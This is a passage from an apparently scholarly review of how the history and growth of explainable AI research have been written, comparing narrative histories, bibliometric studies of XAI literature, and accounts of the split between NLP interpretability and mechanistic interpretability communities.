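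Whether the field seems to have moved forward depends partly on where a history starts. Bollaert and Coppin write that first-wave researchers mainly made explanations for technical teams, without interaction and often without the reason a model had reached one result instead of another. In their account, the second wave began when researchers turned to the social sciences for help with these problems. This describes many methods from after 2016 reasonably well. However, the 2004 system let trainee commanders ask questions, and MYCIN could already tell a doctor why it had ruled out streptococcus. Readers who start with MYCIN instead of feature attribution will therefore see the second wave as partly a return to earlier work and not simply an advance. Bollaert and Coppin admit that their division is arbitrary and that the first wave never stopped.

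### When the decline began and ended

Confalonieri and colleagues place the decline after the mid-1980s, Mueller and colleagues in the early 1990s, and Ronge and colleagues in the late 1990s. Ronge and colleagues use the later date even though they cite Mueller's review for the idea of a winter. The mid-1980s is too early for explanation research as a whole, because Moore and Swartout published their work on follow-up questions in 1989 and Ye and Johnson's experiment with auditors appeared in 1995.

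Confalonieri and colleagues describe REX, a system that Wick and Thompson published in 1992 to explain the conclusions of a separate expert system. REX took some of the facts that the expert system had used or inferred, searched backwards from the conclusion for a line of argument that could support it, and presented the result as a story. Because the argument did not have to follow the expert system's own steps, REX could leave out confusing detail. However, its explanations, unlike a rule trace, were not guaranteed to match what the program had done. Users of post-hoc explanations face the same trade-off.

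Writers date the field's return differently because they look for different things. Ronge and colleagues choose the early 2010s, when neural networks made a comeback. Beaudouin and colleagues choose 2016, partly because the European Union adopted the GDPR that year. The law cannot be the whole cause, because Ribeiro and colleagues released LIME in February and the EU did not adopt the regulation until 27 April, although its drafts were already public. Beaudouin and colleagues also list the needs of deep learning researchers and of companies building safety-critical systems, which fit the timing better.

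The histories also differ on cause and effect. Mueller and colleagues think that explanation research declined because expert systems and AI in general lost favour. Beaudouin and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of explaining neural networks contributed to the decline of machine learning research. They cite no study for this, but they quote a 1993 warning by Gerald Peterson that people would not use neural networks in critical applications unless they could trust them to work reliably. The warning shows early awareness of the problem, but not that the problem slowed research.

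### Research between 1990 and 2015

"Winter" fairly describes what happened to explanation in expert systems, but it fits explanation research overall much less well. Mueller and colleagues sort systems into generations partly by type of design, which makes the quiet period look emptier than it was. They discuss SCHOLAR, a tutoring program from 1970, under the second generation, and they list work from 1995 and 1996 on extracting rules from neural networks with third-generation systems. Their bibliography contains dozens of papers from the winter years.

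**Rule extraction.** In the mid-1990s Craven and Shavlik developed TREPAN, a program that built a readable decision tree to imitate a trained neural network. For example, if a bank's network accepted or refused loan applications, TREPAN could build a tree that imitated its decisions.

1. It runs the network on the applications from the training data and records the answers. The tree will learn to predict these answers, not whether the customers repaid.
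2. It looks for the test that best separates the network's acceptances from its refusals, such as whether the risk estimate is below 63. A test can also combine conditions, for example by requiring any two out of three.
3. Each branch of the tree now contains fewer real applications. TREPAN makes up more that satisfy the tests leading to that branch, with values distributed much as in the training data, and runs the network on them too.
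4. It next splits the branch where there is most agreement to gain, meaning one that many applications reach and where the tree often differs from the network.
5. It stops when the branches contain almost only acceptances or almost only refusals, or when the tree reaches a size limit.

Ordinary tree-building programs run short of data in the lower branches. TREPAN could get as many labelled examples as it needed because the neural network it was explaining could classify any input. LIME later used a similar idea, but only with inputs similar to the single case being explained.

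Researchers judged such trees by their fidelity, the share of cases in which the tree and the network gave the same answer. But the two can agree for different reasons, as in Rudin's rearrest example. Ronge and colleagues make this point about a later tree-extraction method by Bastani and colleagues. They add that Bastani's team showed that people could read the trees, but not that reading them helped people check the original model.

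In 1993, Towell and Shavlik built a network from rules that people had written, trained it on data, and then extracted a revised set of rules. This combined the knowledge of expert systems with machine learning. Confalonieri and colleagues see a future for such combinations in neural-symbolic systems.

A Bayesian network represents causes and effects as linked variables, with probabilities for each link. It can calculate how likely a disease is given several symptoms, but it has no simple chain of rules to print as an explanation, and people often find the arithmetic hard to follow. Around 1990 Druzdzel and Henrion developed scenario-based explanations, which, according to Mueller and colleagues, gave the likelihood of the best option and described less good alternatives. In 1992 Suermondt worked on identifying which evidence had affected a conclusion, by leaving evidence out and measuring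 how much the probability changed. Many feature attribution methods rest on the same principle.

Researchers on recommender systems tested explanations with ordinary users. In 2000 Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl compared many ways of explaining a recommendation and found that users generally preferred a histogram of other people's ratings. But Mueller and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Bilgic and Mooney as evidence that explanations can persuade users to accept recommendations without making them satisfied with their decisions.

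In 2013, Kulesza and colleagues found that the completeness of an explanation seemed to matter more for users' mental models than its soundness, meaning the accuracy of what it included. They also found that oversimplified explanations reduced trust.

Context-aware software adapts to a user's situation, for example by silencing a phone during a meeting. Users can find this confusing because the software acts on information that they did not enter. In 2001 Bellotti and Edwards argued that such software should show users what information the system has and what it is doing. Lim, Dey and Avrahami tested explanations with more than 200 people in 2009. Participants understood a system better when told why it had acted than when told why it had not acted differently. This suggests that contrastive explanations, which compare an outcome with an alternative, may not always be best.

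Other lines of work continued through the same years. Johnson's 1994 Debrief system let simulated fighter pilots justify their actions after a mission. Case-based systems used similar past cases to solve new problems. In a 2005 paper on these systems, Sørmo and colleagues distinguished explaining how a system reached an answer from justifying why the answer was good. Swartout had made much the same distinction in 1981, so at least this part of the earlier work survived. Chari and colleagues also include Semantic Web research on provenance, the record of where information came from and how people or programs obtained it. With this record, an explanation could include the source of a fact as well as the reasoning based on it.

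Tutoring research also produced evidence about learning. Gott reported in 1995 that apprentices with three years' experience outperformed practitioners with at least ten years' experience after using SHERLOCK, a tutoring program for finding faults in electronic circuits, for about 25 hours. Gott attributed the result to realistic practice, so it does not show how much the program's explanations helped.

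### How far to trust a narrative history

A well-read reviewer can recognise relevant work that keyword searches miss, such as papers on "rule extraction" or "intelligibility". Mueller and colleagues, for example, include NUCES, a heart-diagnosis system from the 1990s. Its builders replaced the usual explanation facility with diagrams of an expert's knowledge, which users could explore along with videos and example cases.

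Even an expert reviewer will miss things. Mueller and colleagues added nearly 200 references between the 2018 and 2019 versions of their review, and they acknowledge that it is selective. Other researchers can repeat the search behind a systematic review and check what it left out, which they cannot do when the selection depends on what the reviewers happened to know.

Authors' interests also influence which work they treat as the main line of development. Bollaert and Coppin's history leads to the semantic approach they propose, and Chari and colleagues, who want to combine AI with structured knowledge, give more space to provenance. The final period in each history is therefore partly a recommendation, though this does not make either history wrong. Authors can also use the same evidence differently. Confalonieri and colleagues cite Bilgic and Mooney's study as evidence that rating histograms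 are popular, but omit the warning about satisfaction that Mueller and colleagues take from it.

The histories are not independent, so an error in one can easily spread to the next, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Ronge and colleagues rely heavily on Mueller's review, and Schwalbe and Finzel take their dates for McCarthy and van Lent from other reviews.

Similarity between old and new methods is not enough to establish a lineage either. Ronge and colleagues propose three principles to connect methods from different periods:

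- "Computing Edges" means finding the boundary between one decision and another. An expert system's rules state this boundary directly, whereas LIME has to estimate it.
- "Dimensionality Reduction" means simplifying. Ronge and colleagues partly blame the failure of first-generation explanations on too little of it.
- "Traceability/Blaming", as its name suggests, concerns tracing a result back to whatever was responsible for it.

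These are useful for comparing methods, but they are too broad to show whether one research group influenced another. Almost every explanation simplifies something, so two groups can simplify in similar ways without knowing about each other. The original papers provide better evidence. For example, van Lent and colleagues stated that MYCIN, Debrief and the Explainable Expert System had motivated their work.

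## Publication counts and citation maps of the whole field

Bibliometric researchers start from a database search instead of their own knowledge of the literature, and they can cover thousands of papers because they don't read most of them. But their results depend heavily on the words they search for, which is a problem in a field with several names.

### How a bibliometric study works

A researcher first chooses a database of publications, such as Scopus, Web of Science, OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar. The researcher then writes a query that specifies the search terms, whether to search titles alone or also abstracts and keywords, and any limits on date, language or type of publication. The database returns a record for each match, including its authors, year, keywords and references.

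Cleaning these records can change the results as much as the query does. Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano (2026), in *Multiplex coupling*, analysed 3,628 XAI articles from Scopus, which often lists one cited work in several forms. Merging the variants reduced the distinct references from 177,225 to 147,228. It also nearly doubled the number of references that at least two articles cited, from 8,694 to 16,270, because two variants cited once each became one work cited twice. When the team grouped the articles by their references before and after merging, the two groupings agreed only slightly better than random ones would.

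With clean records, the researcher can count papers per year or draw maps of the field. Three imaginary papers illustrate what the commonest maps measure:

| Paper | Works it cites | Keywords |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Explaining a classifier of brain scans | Grad-CAM, LIME | brain tumour, MRI |
| 2. Explaining a classifier of crop photographs | Grad-CAM, LIME | plant disease, agriculture |
| 3. Predicting survival after brain surgery | SHAP, random forests | brain tumour, MRI |

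- Bibliographic coupling links papers that share references. It links papers 1 and 2, which have two references in common, and leaves paper 3 on its own.
- Co-citation links the cited works. Grad-CAM and LIME have a link of strength 2, because two papers cite both. Later papers can strengthen this link, whereas the references that papers 1 and 2 share will never change.
- Keyword co-occurrence, or co-word analysis, links terms that appear in the same papers. "Brain tumour" and "MRI" have a link of strength 2.

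Bibliographic coupling, co-citation and co-word maps all come from the same calculation. Suppose a matrix **A** has a row for each paper and a column for each reference, with a 1 wherever the paper cites the reference and a 0 elsewhere. The product **AA**ᵀ gives the number of references that each pair of papers shares, and **A**ᵀ**A** gives the number of papers that cite each pair of references. If the columns are keywords instead of references, the second product gives a co-word map.

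The maps would be the same whether paper 2 had used Grad-CAM on every photograph or only criticised it.

### Jacovi's collection of 5,199 papers

Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, tried to collect papers on explaining AI systems even when their authors did not use the name XAI. This took five steps:

1. Search Semantic Scholar for papers whose titles and abstracts contained at least two of 20 keywords. The list included "explainability", "interpretability", "feature attribution", "saliency" and "counterfactual explanation". This produced 3,101 papers.
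2. Add 766 papers from reading lists that other researchers had compiled, for a total of 3,867.
3. Take the 2,000 works that these papers cited most, and pick out the ones about XAI by hand. This added 648, for a total of 4,515.
4. Apply the two-keyword rule to everything that the collected papers cited and everything that cited them, and repeat until nothing new turned up. This added 709, for a total of 5,224.
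5. Remove 25 papers that did not belong, which left 5,199. (One line of the report prints 5119, but the arithmetic and the rest of the report give 5,199.)

Searching with a single keyword let in too many unrelated papers, since "Xai", for example, is also a name. With two keywords, 99 of a random sample of 100 papers were about XAI. That sample measured precision (the share of papers found that were relevant) but not recall (the share of relevant papers that were found). Recall was probably much lower, judging by the later steps. Step 4 found 709 papers that met the same two-keyword rule but that the original search had missed.

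Early work was especially easy to miss because the keywords do not include "expert system", "rule extraction" or "explanation" on its own. A paper on MYCIN could still enter the collection through a reading list or because many collected papers cited it, but most reading lists date from 2018 to 2022. Jacovi acknowledges that the collection favours computer science, influential papers and authors who use the keywords.

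The number of papers generally increased each year, and computer science accounts for most of the growth. Papers in medicine grew exponentially, with especially large jumps in 2016, 2018 and 2021. The same three years stand out when Jacovi removes both computer science and medicine. The charts start in 2013, so they don't cover the supposed winter. The data for 2022 is incomplete because Jacovi collected it that December.

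Papers by authors from different disciplines also made up a growing share of the total, apart from an unusual value in 2016. Jacovi assigned each author to the discipline in which most of their papers fell. Citations between disciplines were often lopsided. Computer scientists cited psychologists' XAI papers more often than psychologists cited theirs, but medical researchers cited computer scientists much more than the reverse. The share of citations from outside XAI was highest for XAI papers in biology, engineering and law, and lowest for those in psychology, business and philosophy. Researchers who study what makes a good explanation therefore seem to have reached mainly other XAI researchers.

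The database's discipline labels are not very reliable. Its psychology papers include *When Explanations Lie*, a technical study of attribution methods for neural networks, and it lists a journal, *The University of Chicago Law Review*, as one of the most-cited law papers. A few such mistakes hardly affect the totals for computer science, but they could easily distort the totals for a small discipline.

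### The most-cited papers

Jacovi also listed the computer science papers most cited by computer scientists working on XAI. Eight of the top ten present ways to explain or visualise what a trained model does. They include LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM, early methods for visualising image networks, and several ways to trace an output back to parts of the input. The other two are Doshi-Velez and Kim's proposal for evaluating interpretability more rigorously and Miller's review of what social scientists know about explanation. The years below are when each paper was first released, which for several was a year or two before formal publication.

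| Paper | Year | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| *Why Should I Trust You?* (LIME) | 2016 | 1.4% |
| *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (SHAP) | 2017 | 1.0% |
| *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* | 2013 | 0.6% |
| *Grad-CAM* | 2016 | 0.6% |
| *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* | 2017 | 0.6% |
| *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* | 2013 | 0.5% |
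| *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* | 2017 | 0.5% |
| *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions* | 2015 | 0.5% |
| *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* | 2017 | 0.4% |
| *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* | 2017 | 0.4% |

All ten date from 2013 to 2017, and none is about expert systems. The search terms are probably not the direct cause, because a cited work did not have to match them. The list of philosophy papers, for instance, includes general books on causality. These authors also cited some old work, and 3.5 per cent of their citations to philosophy went to *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, which Hempel and Oppenheim published in 1948.

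By 2022 no early paper on explanation had become a standard reference as LIME had. This is some evidence of a break with the early work, but it does not show that researchers had forgotten it. The ten most cited papers received only 6.5 per cent of the citations, so papers by Swartout or Clancey could still appear further down the ranking. An author could also have learned about MYCIN from a review and cited only the review.

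The law list does include a paper about work from the earlier period, an introduction to a special issue on HYPO, a 1980s program that reasoned from past legal cases. It received 3.7 per cent of computer scientists' citations to law papers, which would be only two citations, since the percentages in the list fit a total of 54.

Jacovi lists ten computer science papers on XAI that researchers in other disciplines often cited, and seven of them appeared before 2013. The seven include a 1977 paper on detecting data points that have an unusually large influence on a regression, and papers from 2002 and 2004 on measuring how much each input contributes to a neural network. Researchers outside computer science were therefore still using methods from the years that some histories call a winter, even though computer scientists had mostly moved to newer ones.

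### Shared references and shared topics

A list of popular papers doesn't show what people used them for, so Aria and colleagues compared every article in their collection with the others, once by references and once by keywords. Each comparison gives a similarity between 0 and 1. In the example above, papers 1 and 2 would score 1 on references and 0 on keywords, and papers 1 and 3 would score the reverse.

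Rare keywords count for more than common ones. The weight of a keyword is the natural logarithm of the total number of articles divided by the number that use it. After cleaning, 3,488 articles remained in the analysis, so a keyword that half of them used would have a weight of about 0.7, and one that ten articles used would have a weight of about 5.9. Aria and colleagues then connected each article to its nearest neighbours and looked for clusters. They found 22 groups of articles with similar references, which they call roots, and 29 groups with similar keywords, which they call themes. These were the four largest roots:

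| What the articles tend to cite | Articles | Themes with stable links |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys and conceptual papers on explainability | 475 | Explainability itself |
| Grad-CAM, a related method, and deep networks for images | 434 | Grad-CAM and transfer learning; brain tumours and MRI; plant diseases |
| Random forests, gradient boosting and other standard prediction methods | 380 | Remote sensing; XGBoost and Shapley explanations; Shapley explanations in fraud detection |
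| LIME and SHAP | 284 | Predictive maintenance |

Grad-CAM has spread to very different subjects. Studies of brain tumours and studies of plant diseases, for example, largely cite the same papers about explaining image classifiers. The applications have multiplied much more than the underlying methods. An analysis based only on keywords would treat the two subjects as separate topics, which could give the impression that XAI was becoming more diverse.

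Shapley methods, which include SHAP, are harder to place on the map. Articles that list Shapley explanations as a keyword often belong to the root for tree-based prediction methods instead of the one for LIME and SHAP. This is probably because researchers who predict fraud or landslides with tree-based models add SHAP to explain the results but mostly cite work on prediction. For them, explanation may be one step in an applied project rather than the main subject.

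Across random pairs of XAI articles, the correlation between similarity in cited works and similarity in keywords was only 0.04, so one was almost no help in predicting the other. The correlation for a collection of management studies was 0.17, which is also low but much higher. Only 2.3 per cent of the XAI pairs that were neighbours on either measure were neighbours on both.

Shared keywords such as "trust" or "user-centred explanation" are weak evidence that one group built on another's work. Researchers who apply an older method in a new area may share no keywords with their predecessors.

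The finer details of the map are uncertain. Clustering algorithms can group the same articles differently when they process them in a different order. Agreement between separate runs was 0.55 for references and 0.45 for keywords, on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no better than chance. Aria and colleagues therefore combined several runs, then checked which results held when they halved or doubled the number of neighbours. Only 20 of the 50 links between roots and themes held in both cases. Those 20 include Grad-CAM's links to brain tumours and plant diseases, so that pattern deserves more confidence than the map as a whole.

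### What a search for "XAI" leaves out

To build this collection, Aria and colleagues searched Scopus for English-language journal articles with "explainable artificial intelligence", "explainable AI" or "XAI" in the title. The query allowed articles from 2015 onwards, but the oldest result was from 2017, so a plot of the results by year would make the field appear to have begun then.

A title search misses the papers that introduced LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM because their titles contain none of the search terms, even though much of the collection depends on these methods. It also misses Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*. The date limit excludes the 2004 paper on the army training game, which does have "Explainable Artificial Intelligence" in its title. Removing the limit would add that paper, but not *Methods for Generating Explanations* or *Explaining and Justifying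 Expert Consulting Programs*, which were written before anyone used the name.

The query was still reasonable for its purpose, because Aria and colleagues wanted a collection on which to test their mapping method and were not trying to write a history. Older work can appear in the map as references, as random forests do. But all the citing articles date from 2017 or later, so the map includes only the older work that recent authors chose to cite.

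Searches in other databases produce similar gaps. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched Web of Science for "explainable artificial intelligence". They found one work a year from 2004 to 2006, none from 2007 to 2016, two in 2017 and 22 in 2018. The count reached 934 in 2022, 1,274 in 2023 and 1,963 in 2024. Research continued during the decade with no results, when the user studies by Lim, Dey and Avrahami and by Kulesza and colleagues were published.

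The name "mechanistic interpretability" causes the same trouble for newer work. It appeared in only 3 Web of Science publications in 2022, 9 in 2023 and 23 in 2024. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka write that publications focused on this subject began to appear around 2015 and became noticeably more common after 2020. They identify two problems with counting them:

- The search misses relevant papers. Much of the early work appeared on blogs and forums, which these databases do not cover. Some techniques are also older than the name, such as probing, in which researchers train a small classifier on a network's internal signals to find out what information they contain.
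- The search finds irrelevant papers, because biologists and engineers also study mechanisms. This was worst in PubMed, a medical database, where most of the results were about medicine.

The 23 publications from 2024 are therefore a poor measure of how much mechanistic research people were doing. They mainly reflect how many academic authors had adopted the name.

Broader searches find the opposite, with "explainable" the more popular term. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, searched titles, abstracts and keywords in Scopus from 2014 to 2025. They report that papers combining "machine learning" with "explainable" overtook those combining it with "interpretable" in 2022. However, they also describe the "interpretable" combination as the fastest growing, with 8,097 publications in 2025, followed by "interpretability" with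 7,767, and they give no figure for "explainable". These statements are hard to reconcile, so the 2022 change of lead should be checked against the yearly data. In Web of Science, "explainable artificial intelligence" was clearly ahead by 2024, with 1,963 publications compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning".

Another recent study shows how errors can enter between searching a database and ranking the results. *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, by Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues (2026), retrieved 3,000 records from OpenAlex and kept 1,521 after removing duplicates and faulty entries. The search terms included "explainability", and a search this broad should have returned far more records, since other researchers had found 13,961 on XAI in Web of Science alone. The round number may therefore reflect a download limit.

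Their list of the most-cited articles omits SHAP and the original Grad-CAM paper, although it includes a later variant, Grad-CAM++. SHAP came second in Jacovi's list, so the collection most likely missed it. The keyword results are also hard to interpret because the most common keywords, "computer science" and "artificial intelligence", are too broad to reveal much about XAI in particular. Aria and colleagues removed similar labels when they analysed OpenAlex articles on disinformation.

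The apparent size of the field thus varies enormously from one study to another:

| Study | Database and search | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Jacovi | Semantic Scholar; two of 20 keywords, plus reading lists and citations | 5,199 by the end of 2022 |
| Aria and colleagues | Scopus; "XAI" or its full forms in the title | 3,628 from 2017 to 2025 |
| Shrinivasa and colleagues | OpenAlex; several terms in titles, abstracts and keywords | 1,521 from 2016 |
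| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | Web of Science; "explainable artificial intelligence" | 1,963 in 2024 alone |
| Palar and colleagues | Scopus; "machine learning" with "interpretable" | 8,097 in 2025 alone |

A bibliometric study by Russo and colleagues covers 1993 to 2024, going back further than most. It describes a shift from basic concepts to specialised applications in areas such as healthcare, risk management and climate science. Its coverage still starts after MYCIN, XPLAIN and NEOMYCIN, so its "basic concepts" are not the field's earliest.

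### Growth compared with AI as a whole

Between 2014 and 2024, the Web of Science count for "interpretable machine learning" grew much faster than the output of five AI conferences. The count rose from 4 to 960. The conferences, which are the five covered in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, a tenfold increase. One of them, IJCAI, did not meet in 2014, so the true increase was somewhat smaller. If the Web of Science count had also grown tenfold, it would have reached about 40.

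This comparison is rough because it compares papers that use a phrase in one database with all papers at a few conferences. It also exaggerates the increase in actual research, because part of the rise comes from the spread of the name, and a count that starts from 4 can multiply quickly. But the gap is 24-fold, so the share of AI papers mentioning explainability or interpretability very likely increased.

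More recent figures also suggest rapid growth. The Web of Science count for "explainable artificial intelligence" rose by 54 per cent between 2023 and 2024. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* reports a 29 per cent rise in responsible AI papers at leading conferences over the same period, from 992 to 1,278. Responsible AI covers subjects such as fairness as well as explainability, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

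The rest of AI was growing too. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) dates the rise in the number of AI researchers to 2015 and finds a record number of authors in 2023. AI publications continued to increase in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). More researchers can produce more papers on explanation without taking more interest in it, so XAI's share of AI research matters more than its yearly total.

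None of these studies measures that share for the 1980s. The AI field was much smaller then, and several well-known groups were working on explanation, so a comparable proportion of AI researchers may have worked on it, even though they published very few papers by today's standards.

### Popular methods and better explanations

The great majority of XAI papers were published after 2017. The most popular methods are a few years older, and most of them explain already-trained models. Grad-CAM is prominent for images, and SHAP for models of tabular data, such as those used in fraud detection. The field has grown largely by applying these methods to new subjects.

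A study that applies Grad-CAM to diseased leaves adds one to the count of XAI papers and one to Grad-CAM's citations, whether or not the heat map reflects what the model computed or a farmer can use it. The study may contribute to agriculture without improving explanation.

Citations are no better as a measure of agreement. In Shrinivasa and colleagues' list, Rudin's paper against explaining black boxes ranks second, with 8,270 citations, and LIME ranks fourth, with 4,905. If everyone who cited Rudin had followed her advice, post-hoc methods should have become less common. Many probably cited her as a critic of these methods and kept using them, while others cited LIME to attack it. Checking this would require reading the citing papers.

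Articles can also be highly cited because they help readers make sense of a crowded field. Three of the five most-cited articles in the same list are surveys or taxonomies of XAI. These are useful to newcomers, but a survey can attract thousands of citations without presenting a new method or testing an existing one.

To show progress from year to year, researchers would need to apply the same measure of faithfulness or usefulness to methods from different periods. Stanford HAI's 2026 report concludes that there are no standardised data for tracking explainability over time.

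## Studies of the disciplines, authors and funders behind the research

Computer scientists, psychologists, doctors, lawyers and philosophers all study explanation. Jacovi found that citations and co-authorship between disciplines increased up to 2022, but those totals do not show whether particular groups learned from one another. Other researchers have studied this more closely by mapping communities, surveying their members and tracing where prominent authors came from.

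### Machine learning and human-computer interaction

Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems*, mapped the field for researchers in human-computer interaction, who study how people use technology. They started with 104 papers they already considered relevant and added 261 from a Scopus search for terms such as "intelligible", "scrutable" and "black box". Removing papers on unrelated subjects, such as "location transparency" in computer networks, left 289 core papers. They then used Google Scholar to find 12,412 papers that cited these.

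A layout program drew core papers close together when many later papers cited both. Abdul and colleagues identified 28 clusters on the map and sorted them into nine communities. Some clusters had close neighbours, while others stood almost alone:

| Area of research | Close to | Far from |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining expert systems, Bayesian networks and case-based systems | Later intelligent systems, such as recommenders | Recent interpretable machine learning |
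| Explaining classifiers in the mid-2000s | Expert systems and Bayesian networks | Recent interpretable machine learning |
| Extracting rules from neural networks | Little else | Most other clusters |
| Interaction design | Context-aware software | Cognitive psychology and computing theory |

Most successors to the early work on expert systems therefore worked on recommender systems, software agents or context-aware software. The newer machine learning researchers formed a separate branch.

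Abdul and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap: the older methods may be obsolete, the newer ones may address different problems, or the developers of the newer methods may have neglected earlier work. Rule traces could plausibly be obsolete, but obsolescence is a poor explanation for the isolation of rule extraction, because researchers were still publishing ways to extract rules from deep neural networks, the same models that much of the newer work was meant to explain.

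To find out what each community wrote about, the team used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same texts. It treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. For example, an abstract about explaining film recommendations might draw half its words from a topic containing "user" and "trust" and half from one containing "rating" and "item". The program does not name the topics, so the researchers labelled each one after reading its 30 most likely words.

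They ran the model on 6,597 abstracts of citing papers and on 10,891 paragraphs citing a core paper, since these give a better idea of why authors cited it. They then linked topics that often occurred together.

Researchers on intelligent and context-aware systems strongly emphasized testing with users, while those in interpretable machine learning and algorithmic fairness seemed to test mainly on widely available datasets. The first group, which had closer ties to expert systems, therefore paid more attention to whether explanations helped people.

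Within that branch, researchers built both intelligent and context-aware systems that let users ask "why" questions. Abdul and colleagues trace this idea to software engineering research from 2004 onwards, but doctors could type WHY into MYCIN in the 1970s. Even people who study the field's history can therefore credit an old idea to a much later source.

Abdul and colleagues acknowledge that choosing papers by hand may have biased their map. However, they included work on learning to use software because they expected it to be relevant, and the map placed it far from the centre, so their expectations did not fully determine the result. A more serious problem is that they collected the citations by early 2018, so recent work on interpretable machine learning may have looked more isolated than it would a few years later. Still, few of the people citing that work in 2016 and 2017 also cited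 work on expert systems, although they could have.

### Interpretability within language processing

Natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language, has its own interpretability researchers. At ACL and EMNLP, two leading NLP conferences, the number of papers on interpretability and analysis rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023. In *From Insights to Actions* (2024), Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues investigated whether other NLP researchers used this work.

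The researchers began with the papers from both conferences between 2018 and 2023, including 477 on interpretability and analysis. They then added every paper that these cited or that cited them, for a total of 185,384. A classifier assigned the added papers to subjects based on their titles and abstracts. In two checks of how well it recognised interpretability papers, it was right 78 and 88 per cent of the time. The team defined interpretability and analysis broadly, so the category includes studies of a model's limitations that many people would not call explanations.

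Interpretability papers did well on most measures. A randomly chosen interpretability paper from the 2023 conferences would have more citations than a randomly chosen machine translation paper 57.1 per cent of the time. Only papers on ethics and on large language models did better that year. Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the speciality, as was normal for other specialities. Interpretability papers were also unusually likely to lie on the shortest chain of citations between two other papers, which suggests that they connect different parts of NLP.

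Interpretability papers had less influence on the most successful NLP work. Mosbach and colleagues looked at the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, many of which introduced popular models, methods and datasets. According to Semantic Scholar's labels, 22 of them were strongly influenced by at least one interpretability paper. The other 28 often cited interpretability findings but probably did not depend on them.

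The team also read the titles and abstracts of 456 papers that the ten most-cited interpretability papers had strongly influenced. More than a third of them proposed new methods, including ways to reduce bias. Interpretability research can therefore help people build systems, even if it has rarely driven the best-known ones.

Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61 per cent of whom did not work on interpretability. Many of these outsiders reported using it:

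| Effect of interpretability research | People who work on it | People who do not |
|---|---|---|
| Gives them ideas for research | 91% | 60% |
| Changes their view of what models can and cannot do | 77% | 65% |
| Helps them explain their own results | 64% | 59% |

Most respondents thought that progress in NLP would have been slower without these findings, but still possible. Specialists rated the contribution lower than outsiders did. Specialists may have a more accurate view, or they may be judging the average paper while outsiders have read only the best ones. The value also depends on the task. Of the respondents, 72 per cent considered interpretability very important for work on bias, but 31 per cent considered it unimportant for engineering large language models.

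People who answer a survey about interpretability probably care about it more than most, so the differences between their answers are more informative than the fact that 133 of the 138 respondents called the work important. PhD students made up 41 per cent of the respondents, and only five were full professors. The citation graph's starting points also largely exclude machine learning conferences, blogs and forums, where much of the research on mechanistic interpretability appeared.

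### How mechanistic interpretability became a separate community

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe how two groups came to study the same language models without much contact. They found that people used "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways:

- Research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a neural network.
- Any research on a network's internal workings.
- Research by members of one particular community, whatever their methods.
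- All interpretability research, especially on language models.

The first meaning is the strictest. For example, a language model given "ABABA" may predict "B". Researchers have found components called induction heads that attend to whatever followed an earlier "A". To call this a mechanism in the strict sense, they need evidence that these components cause the prediction. Some researchers want an even stricter definition that requires the whole path from input to output, including how the model recognised the repeating pattern.

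NLP researchers were already analysing neural networks in 2016, and they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop on the subject in 2018. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in 2020 in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers about image networks. His approach was substantially new within computer vision, and he wanted to distinguish it from heat maps of important pixels, which other researchers increasingly distrusted.

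In 2021 researchers from that group, by then at the AI company Anthropic, turned to language models. NLP researchers had been studying how such models work internally for years, so the new name no longer marked a clear difference in methods. The main differences were social, as many newcomers came from outside NLP, or even machine learning, and had joined because they worried that advanced AI could threaten humanity. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publication because they thought it would help others build more dangerous systems.

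Many NLP researchers did not know this community existed. Newcomers could easily miss the older work because popular guides often began their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. For example, an influential 2022 guide by Neel Nanda credited activation patching to a paper from that year, although two groups had already used the method in 2020. Activation patching replaces part of a network's internal activity with activity from another run to see how the output changes.

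The newcomers also ran into problems that NLP researchers had already faced. Earlier studies had shown that poorly designed probes (small classifiers that read a network's internal signals) could appear to extract more information from random signals than from trained ones. Even if a good probe finds information, the network may not use it. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the same objection applies to sparse autoencoders, a popular newer tool that splits internal signals into simpler features, unless researchers test the features by intervening on them.

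When the newer community began publishing at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained publicly that it was reinventing their methods. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, criticised one 2023 paper for ignoring about five years of relevant work. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report the newer community's reply that detailed mechanistic accounts gave deeper insight into models. Both sides had a point, since earlier researchers had described individual attention heads, the components that determine which parts of a text a model draws on, but the work on induction heads explained how pairs of them worked together.

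Saphra and Wiegreffe had published in the older community, and much of their evidence for the clash consists of social media posts. They did not count how many mechanistic papers ignored earlier work, so the scale of the problem is unclear. But they list specific precedents that readers can check, and they discussed the history with Olah and Nanda before publishing it.

The separation has since weakened. Researchers from the older community speak at mechanistic interpretability meetings, and many have adopted the name. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, writing a year later, thought that academics in general had not adopted it. Both accounts can be true if the name spread among people who study language models but not much beyond them.

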